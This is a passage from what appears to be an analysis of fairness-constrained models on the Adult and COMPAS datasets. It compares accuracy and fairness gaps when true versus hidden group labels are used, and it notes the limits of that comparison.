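| COMPAS, race | No correction | 68.1% | 0.242 |
| | Constrained with true groups | 67.4% | 0.154 |
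| | Hidden groups | 67.8% | 0.130 |

The hidden-group model lost 1.9 points of accuracy on Adult and 0.3 on COMPAS. Accuracy on Adult varied by about four points between random splits of the data, so the difference from the model with true groups could easily be chance. The two corrected models also use different methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of missing labels.

Hidden groups appear to close the gap better than true ones, which is surprising because they match sex and race poorly. A randomly chosen member of one group scored higher than a random non-member only 70% of the time on Adult and 62% on COMPAS, compared with 50% for guessing. Lin and Booth caution that they assess fairness relative to the estimated attribute, which may limit protection for the true groups.
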